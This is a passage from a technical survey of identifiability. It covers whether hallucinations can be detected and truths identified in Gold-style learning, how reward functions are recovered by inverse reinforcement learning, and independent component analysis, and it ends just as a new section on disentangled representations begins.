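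### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the truth

A language model's fluent but false output is usually called a hallucination. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from correct statements alone. In their framework, each candidate set contains all the statements that are true in one possible world. An adversary picks the true world and lists the statements that are true in it. It also picks a language model, represented by the set of statements the model can output. The detector can check whether any statement belongs to the model's set or to any candidate set. After each listed statement, the detector declares whether the model makes errors. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always correct.

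Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when the class of possible worlds is identifiable in the limit.

Suppose first that some learner can identify the truth. The detector runs this learner and treats its current guess as the truth. At step t, it checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements, and declares an error if the model can output any of them that the guess excludes. Once the guess has settled on the truth, a model that makes no errors passes at every step, and a model whose first error is, say, at position 5,000 in the list fails at every step from 5,000 onwards.

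If a detector exists, a learner can use it by treating each candidate set as a language model. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates, discards any that lack an example seen so far, runs the detector on the rest, and names the first one that the detector clears. A candidate that lacks some truth is discarded when that truth appears. A candidate that contains every truth and some falsehoods fits all the examples, but the detector must eventually flag it. The true set passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before it, so it is eventually the first to pass.

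The two classes of numbers illustrate the equivalence. One contains the finite sets {1, …, n} and the set of all positive integers. If the model outputs every positive integer, the adversary can list 1 until the detector flags the model, then list 2 until the detector flags it again, and so on. Either the detector eventually stops flagging the model while the truth is a finite set, and so misses the model's errors, or the list covers every positive integer and the detector keeps flagging a model that makes no errors. Detection is possible in the class of multiples. If the truth is the even numbers, the greatest common divisor of the listed numbers settles at 2. A detector using that guess clears a model that outputs multiples of 4, and flags one that outputs multiples of 3 as soon as it checks the number 3.

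### What negative examples add

Gold also considered a learner that eventually sees every possible item, each labelled as belonging to the set or not. This learner can identify every countable class in the limit. A class is countable if its candidates can be put in a numbered list, and the learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. A single negative example can now rule out a candidate that is too large.

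Karbasi and colleagues show that labels also make detection possible for every countable class. Their detector reports an error as soon as it receives a statement labelled false that the model can output. It doesn't use the positive examples, or even the list of possible worlds. Once it reports an error, that verdict is certain and final. But even with labels, it can never confirm that a model is free of errors, because the next label might reveal one.

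Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. It supports the practice only in part. The theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually receives a correct label, while human raters label a tiny fraction of what a model could output, and sometimes label it wrongly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can cope with noisy ones. (The number of labels needed is easier to calculate when the possibilities are finite.)

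### Producing new truths without identifying the truth

A learner that will never identify the true set may still be able to produce new members of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task in Gold's game so that the learner must output an item that belongs to the unknown set and that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It succeeds if, after some point, all its outputs are correct. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable class of infinite sets. (A finite set would run out of new items.)

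In a simplified version of one of their examples, one candidate set contains all the integers, and each of the others contains all the integers from some starting point upwards, such as {−5, −4, −3, …}. No learner can identify the true set, because whenever it names the set that starts at the lowest number so far, the adversary can list a lower one. But the learner can always produce a new member of the true set by adding 1 to the largest number so far.

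In this example, every candidate that fits the evidence contains the learner's output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe a class in which no output has this guarantee. Each set is an evenly spaced sequence such as 3, 13, 23, … plus finitely many stray numbers. At any point, the numbers seen so far could all be strays, so no unseen number belongs to every candidate that fits. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding the gap between them to the larger. If the largest stray is 1,000 and the learner has seen 3, 13, 23 and 1,000, it outputs 1,977, which is wrong. Once the adversary has listed both 1,003 and 1,013, the learner outputs 1,023, which is right, and every later output is right too.

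The general algorithm keeps the candidates in a numbered list that contain all the examples so far. It marks a remaining candidate as critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it, so the critical candidates form a chain, each contained in the one before. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs an item from it that the adversary hasn't listed yet. The true set eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain it is removed once the adversary lists an item that candidate lacks. After that, the last candidate in the chain is either the true set or a subset of it, so every output is correct. The algorithm never identifies which candidate in the chain is the true set.

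This guarantee gives no fixed number of examples after which the outputs become reliable. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) improved on it by showing that, for any countable class, some generator becomes reliable after a number of distinct examples that depends on the true set but not on the order of the list. The learner doesn't know the true set, so it still can't tell when it has seen enough.

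### What breadth costs

Correct output alone is a low standard, because a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) make this point in *On the Limits of Language Generation* and also ask for *breadth*, meaning that the generator can eventually produce every unseen member of the true set. They prove that, for most classes, no generator in a large family that includes next-token predictors can achieve breadth while avoiding errors.

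The integer example shows why. Suppose the lowest number so far is −5. If the truth starts at −5, a generator with both properties must eventually stop producing −6. The adversary lists ever larger numbers until that happens, and then lists −6. It does the same with −7, and so on. If this continues forever, the truth is the set of all integers, and the generator has left out part of it infinitely often. A generator that always adds 1 to the largest number avoids this problem, but it never outputs anything lower than what it has already seen.

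Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a similar weakness, because the sets from which it generates may make up a smaller and smaller share of the true set. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with negative examples, a generator can achieve both goals for every countable class. A weaker kind of breadth may also be enough. Karbasi and colleagues cite work by Peale, Raman and Reingold on "representative" generation, which is possible from positive examples for every countable class.

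### Unlabelled pairs and corrupted examples

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that receives pairs in which exactly one item belongs to the true set, without being told which. A set and its complement (everything outside it) allow exactly the same pairs, so if a class contains both, the learner cannot distinguish them from any number of pairs.

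The learner also fails on other classes, such as the sets of multiples of i. The pair (2, 3) fits both the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, because each set contains exactly one of the two numbers. So do (4, 9) and (6, 1). An adversary can cover every multiple of 2 and every multiple of 3 with pairs like these, so the learner can never tell which set is true. Li and colleagues found that the learner can succeed if and only if the class has tell-tales and any two of its sets, neither of which contains the other, overlap and together contain every possible item.

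When some of the data are false, however, pairs can be more informative than positive examples. Suppose that each candidate contains everything except one item. An adversary allowed one false example can list every item, and the list will fit every candidate. But each honest pair must include the missing item, so the learner can count, for each item, the pairs that don't contain it. Only the count for the missing item stops growing, even if a finite number of pairs are false. This no longer works if the number of false pairs can grow without limit, even very slowly. Li and colleagues show that any two hypotheses become impossible to tell apart if the number of false pairs may grow like the logarithm of the logarithm of the total, or about three in the first billion.

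In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop the assumption that the class contains the truth. Their learner receives random examples from any source and looks for the candidate least likely to exclude the next example. If some candidate attains the lowest possible probability of excluding it, the learner's expected shortfall from that minimum shrinks at a nearly exponential rate, even for classes that are not identifiable in Gold's game. This doesn't contradict Gold, because their measure doesn't penalize a candidate for being too large. If the class includes the set of all positive integers, a learner that always names that set gets a perfect score even when the truth is {1}. They also prove that without any assumption linking the source to the class, every generation algorithm fails badly on some source.

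### How far the results apply to language models

Karbasi and colleagues note that their results carry over from examples chosen by an adversary to examples drawn at random. This matters for language models because nobody chooses their training text to defeat them. Suppose the truth is either {1, …, 10} or all the positive integers, and in the second case numbers above 10 turn up on average once in a million draws. If the second case is true, there is still a 99.9% chance that the learner has seen none of them after 1,000 draws.

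Knowing how often each item should appear would help. If the learner knew that the full set produces a number above 10 in one draw out of ten, 100 draws without one would be strong evidence against the full set, since that would happen only about once in 38,000 times. If the learner knew these frequencies for every candidate, and its prior gave some weight to each, it would converge on the truth with probability 1, by Doob's theorem. Frequencies can therefore substitute for negative examples. They help less with rare facts, whose absence from a body of text is unsurprising whether they are true or not.

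The results also depend on there being infinitely many possible statements. If no statement could be longer than 1,000 characters, every set of statements would be finite and would serve as its own tell-tale, so every class would be identifiable in the limit. The impossibility theorem would not apply, but the learner might have to wait until every true statement within that limit had appeared, which could require far more examples than are available in practice.

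Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result suggests real detection is even harder, because their framework leaves out noisy data and limits on computing. That inference is doubtful, since other parts of the framework make the task harder than it is in practice. Their detector must decide whether a model ever makes an error, but a program that correctly judged 95% of individual answers would be useful. Some practical detectors also use a model's internal states, though the example Karbasi and colleagues give trains on labelled statements as well. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes a related objection to an earlier impossibility proof by Xu and colleagues. It accepts the theorems but argues that their definitions and assumptions are too restrictive to capture hallucination in practice.

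The framework also leaves out the logical relations between statements. Suppose every statement has a denial among the possible statements, and either the statement or its denial is true. A list of truths then supplies negative examples, because if "the Seine does not flow through Rome" is on the list, "the Seine flows through Rome" must be false. The truths of one world can never be a proper subset of the truths of another, so every countable class of such worlds satisfies Angluin's condition, and a detector exists by Karbasi and colleagues' theorem. Baccini and colleagues define learning from positive and negative information in this way, as learning where the complement of anything observable is also observable.

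Real text contains no explicit denial of most false claims. Kalavasis and colleagues use the claim that Barack Obama was born on January 1, 1958 as an example of a hallucination, and few people would write that he wasn't. But many pages give his actual date of birth, and since a person has only one, those pages rule out every other date. If a person's date of birth appears nowhere in the training text, the fact that there is only one doesn't help a model find it.

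## Recovering what an agent wants from what it does

A person's behaviour is evidence of what they want, but nobody can directly observe what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work back from behaviour to a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state and action and is meant to represent what the agent wants. Any pattern of behaviour fits infinitely many reward functions, which are observationally equivalent because they lead to the same behaviour.

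Someone who only wants to copy the agent can ignore this problem, but it matters when circumstances change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trading. Investors will trade differently under the tax, so predicting its effect requires knowing what they want as well as how they trade now.

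### An agent that plans well

In the standard model, the world is in one of a fixed number of states. On each turn the agent takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent multiplies a reward t turns away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5, a reward next turn is worth half as much as the same reward now.

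An agent that simply maximised its discounted total reward would reveal very little about that reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. An agent that always takes the same action reveals that no other action is better, but not how much worse the others are.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which gets a bonus for variety as well as its reward. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice, a quantity that is zero if the agent always takes the same action and greatest if it takes all its actions equally often. Let the value function v(s) be the total, bonuses included, that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The best policy is then

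π(a|s) = exp( [f(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)] / λ )

where f is the reward function and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. With λ = 1, the agent takes an action worth 1 more than another about 2.7 times as often, so the frequencies of its choices reveal the strength of its preferences.

Economists reached the same formula without assuming that the agent likes variety. Their agent always takes the option that appeals most, but the appeal of each option fluctuates at random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable fluctuations the two agents behave identically, so no one could tell from a record of states and actions whether a person likes variety or has changing moods.

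### One free number per state

Taking logarithms of the policy and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

An observer who watches for long enough can learn π and the transition probabilities by counting. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows γ and λ. But the observer never sees v, and their first theorem is that for any function v, the formula gives a reward for which π is the best policy and v is the value function.

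The rearrangement shows that every reward that fits has this form. The rest of the proof shows the converse, that every reward of this form fits, by considering the gap between the agent's actual value function and the chosen v. The largest gap is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive when γ is below 1. The smallest gap is at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state.

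Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy fixes only three numbers per state, because the four probabilities must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

### Two rewards behind the same coin toss

Suppose there are two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The agent does each half the time, as if it were tossing a coin. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, so setting v to zero in both states gives a reward of −0.693 for everything. Setting v to 0 in the first state and 1 in the second gives a different reward:

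| Action | Constant reward, v = (0, 0) | Investment reward, v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the first state | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Switch to the second state | −0.693 | −1.193 |
| Stay in the second state | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| Switch to the first state | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Under the constant reward, the agent is indifferent because its actions don't affect its reward. Under the investment reward, choosing to be in the second state next turn lowers the reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 next turn, whichever state the agent is in. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 next turn is worth 0.5 now, so the gain and loss cancel and the agent again chooses between the two states with equal probability.

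If the agent became more patient, with γ = 0.9, the constant reward would still predict 50/50. Under the investment reward, the payment would be worth 0.9 against a cost of 0.5, so the agent would choose to be in the second state with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or 0.60, whether that meant moving there or staying. An observer who had recorded a million choices at γ = 0.5 would have no evidence about which prediction was right, because the difference in value between the two states is a flat direction.

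### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that designers of learning systems can change a reward without changing the optimal policies. In their method, called *potential shaping*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. It works somewhat like paying a hiker for each metre climbed and charging the same for each metre descended, so every route between two points pays the same.

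The investment reward is the constant reward plus shaping of this kind, with a potential of 0 in the first state and −1 in the second. For entropy-regularised agents, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that all rewards that produce a given policy differ only by shaping. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with an equivalent result from 2002. For agents without the bonus for variety, shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity, because a constant reward fits any policy.

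The shaping term contains γ, so a term that cancels out at γ = 0.5 no longer cancels out at γ = 0.9. This is why the two rewards make different predictions at 0.9, even though shaping doesn't change behaviour at the γ it was built for.

A change in the environment can also stop the agent from choosing both actions equally often. Suppose γ stays at 0.5, but "switch" now fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. If the 0.5 is a penalty for arriving in the second state, the agent incurs it only on arrival and still chooses each action half the time. If the penalty is for the action, as in the table, the agent incurs it even when the switch fails, and so chooses "switch" in the first state only about 46% of the time. Ng and colleagues' result covers rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, whereas a reward for the action alone has the old transition probabilities built into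 it.

### A second agent, or a known payoff

The change in patience that separates the two predictions can also identify the reward. Suppose the observer sees another agent with the same reward but γ = 0.9. If the second state is worth c more than the first, choosing to be there next turn lowers the current reward by 0.5c and adds 0.9c in discounted value. The agent therefore chooses the second state with log-odds of 0.4c. If it does so 60% of the time, c is about 1, and if it does so half the time, c is 0. The only remaining uncertainty is a constant added to every reward, which affects no choice.

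Cao and colleagues prove that a reward shared by two agents can be identified up to a constant from their behavior if their discount factors or environments differ enough to separate their value functions. Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a rank test. Each pair of state and action gives one equation, and the unknowns are the two agents' values for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the system is one less than the number of unknowns. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, there were 36 unknowns and the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable up to a constant in every case.

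If only the discount factor differs, the test depends on whether the actions lead to sufficiently different states. In the two-state example they do. If "stay" and "switch" had the same effect, the agent could not act on a preference between the states, however patient it was.

Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of agents can reveal the whole reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the rest of the state and of the agents' actions. An agent may prefer sunshine, but it can't influence the weather, so the preference doesn't affect its choices.

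The precision of the answer depends on how much the agents differ. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.51 instead of 0.9, a c of 1 would move its choices only from 50% to 50.25%. Even after 40,000 choices, that shift would be no bigger than the typical random deviation.

Both agents must also have the same reward, which the observer can only partly check. In the example, if they share a reward, the second agent must choose the second state equally often from either starting point. If it does so 60% of the time from one and 70% from the other, the two agents can't have the same reward. But an agent with a different reward could pass this check by coincidence.

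When economists can observe only one agent, they often assume that they know the payoff of one action in every state. Kang explains that in John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this assumption identifies the rest of the reward. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent.

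That seems too generous if the observer wants to predict behaviour after a change. In the two-state example, suppose the observer sets the payoff of "stay" to zero in both states for convenience. The formula then gives zero for "switch" as well, which predicts a 50/50 split at γ = 0.9. If the true reward is the investment reward, the correct figure is 60%. The zero adds no outside evidence about the reward, unlike an anchor taken from an invoice for a new engine.

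Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the investment reward, under which staying and switching give different rewards in the same state. The assumption works only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects, and it gives a wrong answer if taking an action itself reduces the reward. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method designed to identify which part of an agent's apparent reward is shaping. At its ideal solution, the method recovers the logarithms of the agent's choice probabilities, which the observer could have got by counting the agent's choices. Turning these into a reward requires further conditions, including deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

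### An agent that may plan badly

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its wants into actions, including the sign of λ. A negative λ would describe an agent that favours the actions it likes least. Reversing the signs of λ, the value function and every reward leaves the policy formula unchanged, so the same behaviour could come from an agent that pursues what it wants or from one that pursues the opposite.

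Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner* as any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the complete policy, so they can predict everything the agent will do and would learn nothing from further observation.

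Every reward is compatible with every policy π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward it receives and always return π.

Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wishes she didn't. She may want to stop but be addicted. She may want to smoke and say otherwise out of politeness. She may want nothing and act from habit. She may even want to stop smoking and to say she enjoys it, but always do the opposite of what she wants. Asking her more questions won't show which explanation is true, because her answers are also behaviour, and any answers are compatible with any wants given a suitable planner, the process that turns wants into actions.

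Watching the agent in more environments removed the ambiguity in the two-state example, but it can't remove this one, because a planner can produce any behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that tries to help the agent without knowing its reward. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward compatible with the agent's behaviour under which the machine's shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

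### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so an observer might try to rule it out by preferring simpler explanations. The codebreaker similarly used knowledge of English to rule out keys that produced nonsense. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A common prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length.

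They consider three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

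No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. Each degenerate pair is only slightly more complex than the policy, because a few lines of code can build the pair from it. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.

Simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If a planner p and a reward R fit the policy, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Similarly, we can describe a firm as maximising profit or as minimising loss, and neither description is more complex in any important sense. But a machine that mistook loss for the firm's goal would try to increase the firm's losses.

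These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair requires a very long program. They exclude such languages by requiring that the operations used to build the degenerate pairs and to reverse signs add at most a small number c to a program's length. They leave the choice of c to intuition and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

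In most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Switching languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence outweighs. This doesn't work here because no observation can distinguish compatible pairs, so any advantage the language gives one of them is permanent. A difference of only 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one. A simplicity prior might therefore favour one pair very strongly, but the observer would have no reason to think that the language had favoured the right one.

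The proof shows that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but not that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex. If the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour runs a model of their planning on a model of their wants, then the reasonable pair is also close to the minimum complexity, and might even be slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

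One of those arguments is that a reasonable pair must contain precise figures for every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains these effects, so they don't show that the pair needs information the policy lacks.

A better argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Specifying one reasonable pair therefore takes extra information about whose judgement to use, and when. This supports the conjecture if "reasonable" means agreeing with human judgement, as Armstrong and Mindermann intend. If it means matching how the brain works, disagreement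 between people is not evidence of complexity, but a person might then not endorse whatever in the brain most resembled a reward function.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the planner that always returns π, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer could divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

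### Assumptions about how people plan

The usual response is to assume that people are nearly rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes planners that ignore the reward or reverse it. The assumption can mislead when mistakes are systematic. If someone puts off a task every day, an observer who treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that they don't much want to do it. If people buy a product after seeing manipulative advertisements, the same observer will conclude that they really like it.

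Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as valuing immediate rewards too highly, and inferred these together with the person's preferences. This works to the extent that the list of biases is right. A weaker assumption is that the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at most some fixed amount. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes this among the kinds of evidence its method can use. The assumption rules out any reward under which the agent would fall short by more than that amount, without requiring a model of its mistakes. But it can never rule out a constant reward, under which every policy does equally well.

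Another approach is to learn people's biases from tasks with known rewards. Suppose someone who chooses between two prizes, one worth 1 more than the other, takes the better prize 73% of the time. In the entropy-regularised model, that gives λ = 1. If they took the worse prize 73% of the time, λ would be −1. The observer can then use λ to infer unknown rewards. If λ is 1 and the person chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, tea is worth about 2 more to them. The known prizes are a verification signal for the planner. The inference also assumes that people choose drinks in the same way as they choose prizes, but someone may choose prizes more carefully.

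Armstrong and Mindermann describe *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019) as a promising first attempt. The method starts with a flexible model of a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. But all compatible pairs of planner and reward function fit that behaviour equally well, so the starting point must determine which pair the method reaches, as it does for gradient descent on a flat line of solutions.

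Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any solution needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is don't imply any statement about what ought to be. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. People's agreement doesn't show that these assumptions are correct.

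Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that his cards are better. The call fits both explanations, but if her decisions came from a readable program, the observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when she was likely to win or likely to lose. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish in a brain.

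### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer can decide safely without knowing which reward is true if every remaining candidate leads to the same decision. For example, a machine that copies the agent at γ = 0.5 in the two-state world will do equally well under the constant reward and the investment reward.

Lazzati and Metelli extend this idea to cases where the candidates don't quite agree. They call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible set*, and choose the decision whose worst loss across that set is smallest. This worst loss also measures the loss that the remaining ambiguity could cause. According to them, most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as true.

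Suppose the constant reward and the investment reward are the only candidates, and the task is to predict how often a patient agent, with γ = 0.9, will choose the second state. The answer is 50% under one reward and 60% under the other. An observer who picked one reward could be wrong by 10 percentage points, while one who predicted 55% would be wrong by 5. A reward that predicts 55% would give the second state an extra value of about 0.5, which neither candidate does. Lazzati and Metelli also find that the best reward to report may lie outside the feasible set.

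The method is cautious, and it is only as good as the feasible set. If the observer allows every planner, every reward is feasible, and the smallest worst loss may be too large to accept. But the observer can see this from the measure and look for more evidence instead of acting.

The natural measure of error for imitation ignores the ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they scale the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss, so an error along a flat direction counts as zero. Fast convergence by this measure means that the observer is learning to reproduce the behaviour, but the observer may still learn nothing about the features that the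 behaviour doesn't reveal.

A new environment is a harder test of a recovered reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity is harmless exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the candidates further. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent, the reward was never fully identifiable, because the agent cannot control the wind. But any reward that fitted four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, gave the best policy under every other wind pattern. In an economic model of a firm's investments, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but two experts were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour when its productivity became much more volatile.

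The ambiguity can become harmful when the observer's own behaviour changes what the agent does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers cases such as a ranger trying to anticipate a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols a site on half of days. One poacher values a day's hunting at 1 and being caught at −1. Another values hunting at 2 and being caught at −3. Both expect a gain of 0.5 from hunting, so in the entropy-regularised model with λ = 1 both hunt on 62% of days. If the ranger patrolled on 80% of days, the first poacher would still hunt on 55% of days, but the second would hunt on only 40%. A ranger who never varied the patrols could not tell how much increasing them would reduce hunting.

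Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this problem persists however long the observer watches. If the observer always plays the same way, no method can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that its strategy will come within some fixed amount of the best. They also give a method that varies the observer's play to get informative responses, and show that the gap between its strategy and the best one shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

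## Recovering hidden causes from unlabelled data

An agent's reward is one kind of *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity used in a model to explain the data. Other examples are the separate voices in a recording of a crowded room and the correct answer when several annotators' labels conflict. Sometimes the observer doesn't know what the latent variables are and hopes to discover them from the data.

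### Rotating two Gaussian causes

Suppose two independent hidden causes, s₁ and s₂, each follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An observer records two measurements, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂ − s₁.

The probability density of the two causes is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on their distance from the origin. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2 without changing that distance. So t₁ and t₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. The measurements are x₁ = √2 t₁ and x₂ = √2 t₂, so if t₁ and t₂ are the causes, each measurement depends on only one of them.

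The shared-cause and separate-cause accounts imply exactly the same distribution for the data, so no sample can show which pair of causes is real. Every other angle gives another equivalent pair, so the angle is a flat direction.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Ten measurements have 55 variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 coefficients of a model that mixes ten causes into them. Statisticians have long known this ambiguity from factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. When there are fewer causes than measurements, the data can still provide partial information about the causes. If two causes drive ten measurements, for example, an observer may be able to find the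 plane in which their effects lie, but not the direction of each cause within that plane.

### Causes that are not Gaussian

Now suppose each cause is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variances and covariances are the same as before, but the observer sees only four points: (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0). Exactly one measurement is zero at each point, so the measurements depend on each other, which rules out the separate-cause account.

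The same thing happens with almost any other distribution. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are independent, that the logarithms of their densities are smooth functions L₁ and L₂, and that rotating the causes by an angle θ gives another independent pair, t₁ and t₂. The log-density of an independent pair is a function of t₁ plus a function of t₂. Differentiating it once with respect to each must give zero, so

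sin θ cos θ × [L₂″(s₂) − L₁″(s₁)] = 0

for all values of s₁ and s₂. If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, sin θ cos θ is zero, and the rotation merely swaps the causes or reverses their signs. At any other angle, L₁″ and L₂″ must equal the same constant, which happens only if both causes are Gaussian. One Gaussian cause therefore does no harm. Considering only rotations is enough, because the observer can first rescale and combine the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

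Hyvärinen and colleagues give a version of this proof for any number of causes, and credit the general result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. The method based on this result is called *independent component analysis*. Comon's 1994 paper, *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, made the method well known and gave an efficient algorithm for it.

One way to find the causes is to look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts. For the causes that equal +1 or −1, the average fourth power of the data in a direction at angle θ to s₁ is 1 + sin²(2θ), after scaling the variance to 1. This average is 1 along the true causes and 2 halfway between them. For Gaussian causes it is 3 at every angle, so this method cannot identify them.

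The order and scale of the causes remain unknown. Doubling a cause and halving its effect on every measurement leaves the data unchanged, and so does reversing both signs. These ambiguities rarely matter when separating two voices. Under similar assumptions, non-Gaussian data can also reveal which of two variables causes the other.

The observer can partly check the method's assumptions. If the data look Gaussian in every direction, the method can't separate the causes. If the least Gaussian directions depend on each other, the data did not come from a linear mixture of independent causes.

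### Nonlinear mixing

The problem returns if the causes can combine in any smooth, reversible way. For example, in data on people's heights and weights, let z be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, z is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height. Height and z together determine weight exactly, so they could be the two independent causes of the data.

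The construction works just as well in reverse, with weight as one cause and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight as the other. It also works with many other combinations of height and weight as the starting point. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as a hidden cause.

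Non-Gaussian causes don't help if nothing limits the mixing function. An observer can give a false cause any distribution, including the true cause's, by replacing each value with the value at the same percentile of that distribution. Darmois published a construction of this kind in 1952. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case.

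### The search for disentangled representations

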